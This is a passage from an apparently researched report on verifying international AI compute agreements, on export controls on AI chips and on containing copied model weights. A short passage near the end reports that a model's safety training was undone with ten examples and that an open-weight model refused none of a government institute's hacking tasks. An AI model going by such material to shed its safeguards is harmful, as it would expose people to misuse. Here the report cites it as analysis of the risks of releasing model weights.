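| Newer chips | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| Newer chips and better methods | 4,300 | 9 MW |

The last run, at about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would also be below the threshold unless the threshold had fallen too. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could indefinitely prevent runs of a fixed size or models with a fixed level of ability. They think verifiers should monitor the frontier so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could buy more time by limiting chip production, though at a high cost.

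### Security features inside the chips

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks on its own. One uses security features inside the AI chips and offers the clearest view, because the chips handle the actual code, data and model.

The monitored country's own chips would supply the evidence. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved basic software. That software could keep a log of the chip's work and sign it with a secret key that the owner can't read. Confidential computing seals off a program and its data even from the operator of the machine. The secretariat could use it to run a program that both countries had read beforehand. The program would add up the operations in a training run and return only the total, so neither the model nor the training data would leave the site.

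Parts of this already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced forms of confidential computing, and the British AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests in private. However, both sides in that pilot wanted it to work, whereas the secretariat would be dealing with a government that might not want it to.

The main weakness is the security of the chips. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust evidence from each other's chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in the current or next generation of AI chips are robust enough.

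Scale is another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the engineering behind such proposals, finds that confidential computing suits tasks on a single chip but cannot yet verify a training run spread over thousands. The H100 chip already counts its own operations, but its designers built the counters for debugging and did not make them tamper-resistant.

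### Devices that monitor the chips from outside

Two other layers use separate equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres and both countries could take apart and examine, so neither side would have to trust the AI chips.

Network taps record a random sample of the data passing between chips. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange their results, and the secretariat could compare the sample with the traffic the declared work should have produced. Capturing all of this traffic would require chipmakers to redesign some of the equipment next to the chips. Taps placed further away would be easier to install but would capture less. They would also be useless on encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the key.

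A tap that copies a rival's data could be very useful for spying, so much of the research concerns how to make one that both sides can accept. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, an American research group that works on dangers from advanced AI, describes a design in which no digital component has to be trusted by both sides. It relies on repeating calculations on different machines, comparing the answers and physically watching the equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post about the same design, sets a realistic standard for such a system. Any evasion should be very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and the system should not make the monitored site easier to hack.

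Analogue sensors measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals instead of reading data. They can indicate roughly how much computing a site did but not what it was for, so Baker and colleagues pair them with a partial rerun of the declared work. The developer saves its progress at regular intervals, and the secretariat reruns a random sample of the intervals on its own secure machines and checks that its results roughly match the developer's. If the sensors show much more computing than the declared work needed, the declaration is incomplete.

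Inspectors may need to repeat only a small part of a training run to check a developer's records of it. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 segments and the records for a tenth of them are false. If inspectors repeat 29 segments chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one with false records, and the work takes 1,000 H100s just over a week. Recognising that the records are false is harder, because a developer might be able to produce records that look right without having done the computation. Researchers have tests for this, but they can't prove that any of them are reliable.

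A stronger option would be a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a calculation was done correctly that reveals nothing else about it. According to recent reviews, such proofs are impractical for frontier training because producing them takes so much computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues dispute this, and MIRI's design calls for switching to them if they become practical.

Sensors are simpler, but an accurate system might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm. Software that also uses network and chip data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against an operator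 trying to fool it. If one job in a thousand were an undeclared training run, a system that was wrong 5% of the time would flag about 50 legitimate jobs for every undeclared run.

### Finding undeclared chips

Taps and sensors work only where someone has installed them. To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from manufacture to destruction and regularly checking the locations of a random sample.

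Inspectors can detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a registry lists two million chips and 32,000 of them are missing from their recorded locations. Inspectors who check 186 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If better technology has reduced the number of chips a violator needs to 4,300, inspectors must check about 1,400 for the same chance of detection, which is still manageable. A single missing chip would prove little, since companies lose and scrap equipment, but inspectors would know where to look next.

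Some checks do not require a visit. A trusted server can test how far away a chip is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go there and back, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

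These checks all fail for chips that never entered the registry, including those sold before it began. Baker and colleagues mention estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024, so a registry that started now would have a large stock to trace. Satellite images, suppliers' records and financial audits could help, but Baker and colleagues consider these methods too limited or too easy to evade to be relied on alone.

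### People who might know

The other three layers depend on how many people a large training run involves. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, also lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, along with audits, software and hardware.

Under a whistleblower programme, employees could privately see some of what their employer had declared and report anything false. Regular meetings in person with the secretariat would make it harder for a company or government to silence them. Inspectors can also interview employees who may not intend to reveal anything, and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Finally, intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the other country's permission, and they have often alerted the IAEA to violations.

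Governments could quickly start relying on insiders to report violations because this needs no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, without counting many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did, compared with 26% for 30 people. But people in a secret project are not independent, since the same loyalty or fear can keep all of them quiet. A state that punishes leaks severely would also be harder to monitor this way than one with a free press.

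AI itself may weaken these layers. As it takes over more of the programming and research, fewer people need to know what a training run is for. Some people would still be involved, such as managers and data center technicians, but the technicians may not know which model the chips are training.

### How soon the technology could be ready

Ansari sorts twenty hardware measures by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one:

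| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections |
| Needs more engineering | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, locating chips by timing signals |
| Needs research | Secure compute meters on chips, cryptographic proof of training |
| Speculative | Runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically |

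The measures a treaty most needs are the least developed. Billing records help a government regulate its own cloud companies, but a rival government could falsify them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take leading chipmakers 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers had begun when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, so it could be harder to get every manufacturer to include the meters.

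Ansari argues that the hardware needs to show signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than to resist it completely.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is much more optimistic. It argues that inspectors working alongside laboratory staff, with digital records and the right to question employees, could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A pause on training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

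The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a shutdown is much easier to check than a limit. An inspector can see that a data centre has no power. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, even an inspector in the same room as a running computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Daley's agreement would leave every data centre running, so inspectors would need those tools to check it. Simple inspections would still find some violations, especially if employees talked, but they could not give either government much confidence that a very large site had declared everything.

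### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The nuclear inspection system is a good model for finding AI data centres and counting the equipment in them. AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, and fewer than two dozen factories could make the advanced types as of 2023. Electricity companies, builders and equipment suppliers have records of the large data centres that house the chips. Inspectors could visit a data centre during construction to check that it had no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

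Nuclear inspection is a less useful guide to checking what AI chips are used for. A centrifuge has few uses besides separating isotopes, but the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions and forecast the weather, all in the same week. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas computation leaves no lasting trace on a chip, so evidence that a chip helped to train a forbidden model has to be recorded at the time and kept safe.

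A model's capability also cannot be measured the way an isotope can. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example of reliable measurement from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, write that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

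This is a good reason to prefer an agreement based on counting operations, like Daley's, to one that bans a dangerous ability. Inspectors can also check an AI developer's figures by repeating part of a training run, if the developer has kept the records, whereas nuclear inspectors cannot repeat a year's work at a plutonium plant.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that the problems of AI verification interact, so improving one area can make another worse. He starts from Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections reveal military secrets as well as cheating.

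This could happen with power monitoring. Hourly readings for a whole building would reveal little beyond how busy it was, and inspectors might not be able to tell from them whether the site had done an undeclared training run. Rapid readings from every chip would resolve more questions, but a skilled analyst might also use them to work out how efficiently the monitored country trains its models. That country could insist on blurring the readings, which would bring back some of the doubt. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find both violations and secrets in the blurred data. Politicians who opposed the agreement could then cite any remaining doubt to demand more detailed readings.

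Lawfare has published a more hopeful argument. Cryptographers have spent decades developing ways to run an agreed calculation on private data and reveal only the result and evidence that the calculation was done correctly. If these methods worked on frontier models, the United States and China could check each other's compliance without exposing their secrets, and AI would no longer fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

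The weak point is again the machine that runs the calculation. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small secure cluster. The inspecting country would supply and secure the computers so that it could trust the answers, while the monitored country would control everything that left the building so that only the agreed result got out. Neither country would need to trust the other, and the arrangement would greatly reduce the conflict that Daley describes for declared runs.

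A machine that reveals only the agreed answer would help less with undeclared sites than with declared ones, because the search for hidden sites depends on lists of chips and data centres, on visits and on intelligence, all of which reveal more than a yes or no. A list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. Daley's claim is therefore probably right for today's tools, but how far it continues to apply depends on whether engineers can build machines that reveal only the agreed answer.

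### Politics and preparation

Panda and his co-author James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, put more weight on politics. They accept that nuclear verification has been limited by the available technology, but argue that the main obstacles have been political, both within and between countries, and expect the same for AI. Even the best technical proposals have to become a diplomatic agreement with lasting institutions.

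They nevertheless want technical work to start now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. A good Cold War precedent is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured underground nuclear explosions with their own instruments. A treaty limiting the size of such tests had been waiting for ratification since 1974, partly because Americans doubted that anyone could verify it, and it came into force in 1990. The experiment was not the only reason, since relations between the two governments had improved greatly by then, but it gave officials tested methods to use when the opportunity came. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for each country to monitor one harmless training run in the other's territory.

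Daley and Panda are closer than this difference in emphasis suggests. Daley also sees the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections as political, and his account of how verification fails includes domestic opponents. Better technology cannot settle how much doubt a government should accept, but it can reduce the doubt and the amount of secret information each side has to reveal. That makes it easier for politicians who want an agreement to argue for one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly argues that near-term research and policy can improve the prospects for later agreements by lowering their cost and easing security concerns.

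Some of this work has begun. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss confidential computing, sensors and repeated calculation, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In November a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which groups the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure. The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust, but cautions that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

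Research on monitoring has lacked money more than ideas. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one of the main types of monitoring device, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware after an announcement in 2025. By comparison, the 32,000 chips in the example run would cost $960 million at $30,000 each.

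## Export controls from nuclear suppliers to AI chips

Unlike inspections, export controls do not need the target state's permission, because the countries that make sensitive equipment can refuse to sell it. Governments have used these controls against weapons programmes for half a century, and since 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips from China.

### How a supplier group works

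A supplier group's main job is to agree on a list of items that need an export licence. Officials and engineers from the member governments decide at what point an ordinary product becomes sensitive, for example how strong a metal tube must be to suit a centrifuge. Each government then writes the list into its own law. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its government for a licence. The government considers who the buyer is, what the item is for and whether the buyer might pass it on, and it approves most applications.

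A buyer that one country turns away can try another. Members of the nuclear, chemical and missile groups therefore notify each other when they refuse a licence, and promise not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting the government that refused. Wassenaar members also report refusals, but their obligation is weaker, since a member that approves a sale another has refused only has to tell the rest afterwards.

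All four groups decide by consensus, so any one participant can block a decision. They have no inspectors or penalties, so members can interpret the guidelines as they like. In 2020 the United States failed to persuade the missile group to relax its rules for slower drones, then relaxed them for its own exports.

The groups differ in what they cover and in whether Washington's main rivals belong:

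| Group | Began | Main coverage | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Reactors, fuel, enrichment equipment, related dual-use goods | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients for chemical weapons, pathogens, toxins, equipment for making them | Outside | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Member | Outside |
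| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms, dual-use electronics, machinery and software | Member | Outside |

The Australia Group began after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, having bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. The Missile Technology Control Regime is strictest about systems that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, roughly what a simple nuclear warhead would need, and its members have promised to refuse most such sales.

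### India's test and India's exemption

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never signed the NPT, so it broke no treaty, but the suppliers realised that their exports had helped India build the device.

Some nuclear suppliers already belonged to the Zangger Committee, which, as Nelson describes, NPT members had set up to work out the treaty's requirements for exports. France was a major supplier but had not joined the treaty, so it was not on the committee. After India's nuclear test, seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group adopted its most important condition, that members would sell reactors and fuel to a state without recognised nuclear weapons only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear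 facilities. India could not meet that condition without giving up its bombs.

The United States later decided it wanted India as a partner and asked the group for an exemption. India offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to keep its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted, and under the consensus rule any one of them could have blocked it. They gave way in September 2008 after heavy American pressure.

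Supporters pointed out that inspectors would see more of India's reactors. Critics objected that India was getting the trade that other states had earned by renouncing the bomb, and that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons. Both sides were right, but the harm to the principle of reserving trade for states that renounce the bomb outweighed the benefit of the extra inspections, because the exemption showed that a country could build the bomb, wait and still get the benefits. China has since sold more reactors to Pakistan, which has no exemption. It argues that an agreement made before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 covers the sales. The episode suggests that a veto is much less useful to a small state such as Ireland than to a great power.

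### Resolution 1540

The supplier groups do little to restrict exports from countries that do not belong to them. From the 1980s until 2003, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of the parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which belonged to none of the groups.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It forbids states to help non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and requires states to make such activity a crime. States must also guard the relevant materials, police their borders and control exports. Some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for every other state.

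By the time of a 2022 review, about 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the Council's committee at least one report on what they were doing. These reports are governments' own accounts, and the committee has no inspectors to check them. Many states have passed laws against the weapons themselves. Fewer have detailed rules for securing biological materials or checking exports, often because they lack the money and staff or make nothing that a weapons programme would want. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict export controls on dual-use technology, with nearly 150 others in a "grey zone" of weak oversight. That standard is broader than the resolution's, but the gap between reporting and enforcing is still large.

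The resolution might cover some AI without amendment. It applies to technology on national control lists that could be used to design the banned weapons. A government that listed a biological AI model for that reason could therefore argue that the resolution applies to the model, though other states would not have to agree.

### Wassenaar after the invasion of Ukraine

Wassenaar replaced COCOM, a Cold War group of 17 Western-aligned states that kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and let any member veto another's sale. After the Soviet collapse, COCOM's members wanted to give Russia access to the world market in high technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and they began negotiating a successor in 1993. Russia joined the new group. Members could no longer veto each other's sales, but any member, including Russia, could block changes to the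 control list.

Russia has used that power to block additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *EU updates dual-use control list*. Members still agree on changes in less contentious areas. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) includes revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors, parachutes and paragliders. It does not mention quantum computers or advanced chips, which other members had started to control on their own. Russia has also been delaying the admission of new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

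The other 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and creating one would need Russia's vote. Starting a new group is possible, but many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and CSIS reports that European governments are wary of joining a group that China would see as aimed at it.

Governments began copying each other's controls. During 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, Japan and others tightened national rules on items such as quantum computers and semiconductors. In September that year, to encourage more countries to join, the United States let American companies export 24 listed technologies without individual licences to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the technologies. The governments didn't need to reach consensus, because each could match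 the American rule when it was ready.

Separate national lists created a problem inside the European Union, where goods can move freely from a country that controls them to one that does not and be exported from there. The European Commission could update the common list only to reflect commitments that member states had accepted in the supplier groups, and Russia was blocking those commitments. The member states got around this in May 2025 by telling the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" (European Commission, 2025), even though the group as a whole had not.

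The resulting list took effect on 15 November 2025. It covers quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, some advanced computing chips and machines for making peptides, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Britain adopted broadly matching entries a month later, the law firm Pillsbury reports in *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission used the same method to add more computing chips and the electronic assemblies that contain them, subject to a two-month review by ministers and the European Parliament, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). This is a real change from 2024, when the Centre for Future Generations found that AI chips were not explicitly on any widely accepted multilateral list.

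SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that states are increasingly acting alone or through alternative frameworks, but that nobody made a significant effort to dismantle the existing groups in 2025, which seems sensible. Russia's absence from the new controls does little harm, since it sells few advanced chips or quantum computers. China's absence matters more. It has never applied to join Wassenaar, according to a diplomat quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), and as its technology improves, it can sell what the members refuse to.

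### Why AI chips are easy to restrict

The advanced chip industry has more bottlenecks than most. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC needs, which print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A new factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and much of the skill needed to run one comes from years of finding out why chips fail, so a competitor cannot get it by stealing designs.

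The United States needs few partners to restrict much of the trade in AI chips. It claims authority over foreign-made chips if they were produced with American software or equipment, as nearly all advanced chips are. Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of chipmaking machinery, joined the restrictions on China in 2023.

### American chip controls since 2022

The first controls, from 7 October 2022, applied to chips that were above set limits both for calculation and for the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, for the Chinese market. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a well-known model on H800s, as Allen, in *Written Testimony*, told Congress in 2025. The revised rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that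 gap. (The bureau, usually called BIS, is the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls.) It dropped the test of connection speed and relied on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

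The main limit was 4,800, so slower connections no longer helped.

The United States has since moved to tighten its controls and then to loosen them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of the H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Sellers must have each shipment tested in the United States, and China may receive at most half as much of a product's computing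 power as American customers do. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Chinese companies also had ways to use American chips without importing them. Quartz (2026) reported that some may have bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, although it is unclear how many. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Others rented computing power from foreign data centres, where the chips' owners were not Chinese.

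### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the restrictions by renting computing power. American export law deals mainly with goods and technology, and renting out a computer has not usually counted as exporting it, so the rule controls the export of the chips instead. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if the chips are resold or their use later changes.

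"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. For H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is a low limit. At the speed assumed in the previous section's example, 760 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than ten years.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that operate as one. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips at each of twenty unconnected sites. It would be difficult to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But the company could use them to answer customers' questions or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, since those tasks are easy to split between sites. The rule restricts large training runs more than the growing amount of work that follows them.

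Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Malaysia is included even though, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025), it introduced its own controls on the export and transit of AI chips in July 2025. The rule formally rescinds most of the January 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

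### Do the controls work?

The best recent evidence that chips constrain Chinese AI companies comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Unnamed sources say that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Another, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters in November but has fallen behind, and the new rule could delay the release into 2027.

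These reports require careful interpretation. Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off, made days after the rule took effect. Z.AI was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The rental price of one of Nvidia's newer chips also fell 7% in the weeks around the rule's publication. That drop is consistent with Chinese customers leaving the market, but it could have other causes.

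Even the forecast implies a modest effect. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average. If it releases one every year, the average is six months. Users would be working with models three months older on average, and would also lose any capability that each release lacked because it had less computing power behind it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may trail their competitors by at most nine months.

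Distillation offers some indirect evidence that the chip restrictions constrain Chinese developers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes the use of American models' output as partly a way to offset the restrictions. CNAS (2026) also notes that distillation saves Chinese developers' limited computing for other uses. But distillation is cheap and effective, so companies with plenty of chips would probably use it too.

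The first argument against the controls is that smugglers evade them. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The example run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 H100s, so the low estimate would be too few for one run and the high estimate would be enough for several at once. According to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, White House official Michael Kratsios suggested in July 2026 that Moonshot had evaded the chip controls to build its Kimi K3 model, and the Commerce Department was investigating.

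Chinese manufacturers could also replace the chips that export controls block, though for now a shortage remains. American officials estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia shipped well over a million H100s in 2024. But the controls guarantee Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) lists five assumptions in American policy that could fail, including the assumption that the controls will hold back China's own chip production.

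The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and Kimi K3 performed well enough that Washington accused its developer, Moonshot, of copying. One expert told DW that the controls had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". This may be true, but it doesn't show that the controls have no effect, since an efficient laboratory would do even better with more chips. Z.AI claims that a new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters match others with two to three trillion, but the company still wanted to train a larger model.

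The controls have probably put China some months further behind. Nobody has measured the delay, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unrestricted access to chips. A delay of months would mainly give defenders time, as with holding back Claude Mythos Preview.

### Denying a rival and agreeing with one

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the AI chip controls both restrict sales, but the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to the nuclear group together and restricted sales to other countries. Most of those countries had already promised not to build nuclear weapons, and a buyer that accepted full safeguards could buy a reactor. The closest precedent for the chip controls is COCOM, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the communist bloc. The United States now restricts chip sales to China, the other leading AI power, while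 continuing to build stronger models itself, and no set of promises would get China unrestricted supply.

The American case is that waiting for China to agree would mean giving up the advantage. Chips can go into military systems as easily as commercial ones, and CNAS reports that China's security apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernisation and mass surveillance. There is no tested way to check a promise to use chips peacefully. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to spread American technology for legitimate business while protecting national security. Governments can also impose controls without a treaty and tighten them within weeks.

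China argues that the United States uses security as a pretext for holding back a competitor. It brought a complaint against the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. A year earlier, it had sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on technology for peaceful purposes. That argument appeals to developing countries because it resembles Article IV of the NPT. China has also rejected the newer accusations about distillation. In a statement translated by CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry argues that the practice is common in both countries.

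US conduct gives China's argument some support. In November 2025 the United States suspended for one year a rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, in exchange for a pause in China's controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). China dominates the supply of rare earths, which many high-technology products need, so it can also deny other countries important goods. Governments do trade away security measures for something valuable, but a restriction that the United States will exchange for minerals, or relax to help American business by allowing H200 sales, looks more like economic bargaining than an attempt to keep a dangerous technology from spreading.

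The American argument is stronger in the short term because export controls already exist and a verified agreement does not. Over time, however, denial gives the target state a strong incentive to fund substitutes and tolerate smugglers, whereas a state that has accepted a limit has some reason to help enforce it. Smuggled chips are also the most likely to be missing from any registry that inspectors might later rely on.

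A true supplier group for AI chips would need very few members. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could cover most of today's supply, although Taiwan is outside Wassenaar and follows its lists voluntarily. China would have little reason to cooperate while it is mainly a buyer. That could change if Huawei begins exporting large numbers of advanced chips, because China would then have to decide which countries it wanted to have them. The Soviet Union, similarly, was already a nuclear supplier when it joined the talks in London.

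## Controlling AI models and findings that can be copied

Export controls can slow the training of a new model, but they do little about one that already exists. A state that hands over eight kilograms of plutonium no longer has it. When South Africa gave up its six nuclear bombs, IAEA inspectors could compare the remaining uranium with the enrichment plant's records. Inspectors would have no comparable way to confirm that a company had deleted every copy of a model.

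Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If each takes up one byte, the weights would fit on a single large disk. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying them would take:

(2.8 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ ≈ 2,240 seconds

Copying the model's weights would take about 37 minutes. Running the copy is more expensive. The weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, which would cost about $1 million at $30,000 each, though a user could rent them by the hour. A chip shortage therefore limits how many copies people can run, but not how many they can store. A mathematical discovery is harder to contain than a model, because it may fit on a few pages and anyone who understands it can remember it.

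### How capability spreads

An AI capability can spread when a developer publishes a model's weights, someone steals them, a competitor trains on the model's answers, or another team develops the same capability independently.

Any control over open release has to come before publication. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Before publishing, developers can test a model, delay its release or try to remove a dangerous skill. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. The model might have been more dangerous without this step, but in December AISI found that it refused none of the institute's hacking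 tasks.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Anyone who has a model's weights can do the same in private.

Companies can protect a model's weights against theft in ways that would not work for a short mathematical proof. The size of the weights helps because it makes them slow to copy over a restricted connection. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them to 10 megabits per second, copying them would take about 26 days instead of 37 minutes, which would give its security staff a chance to notice. Companies can also use confidential computing, but Gomes finds that most such systems still run on ordinary processors and are practical only for smaller models.

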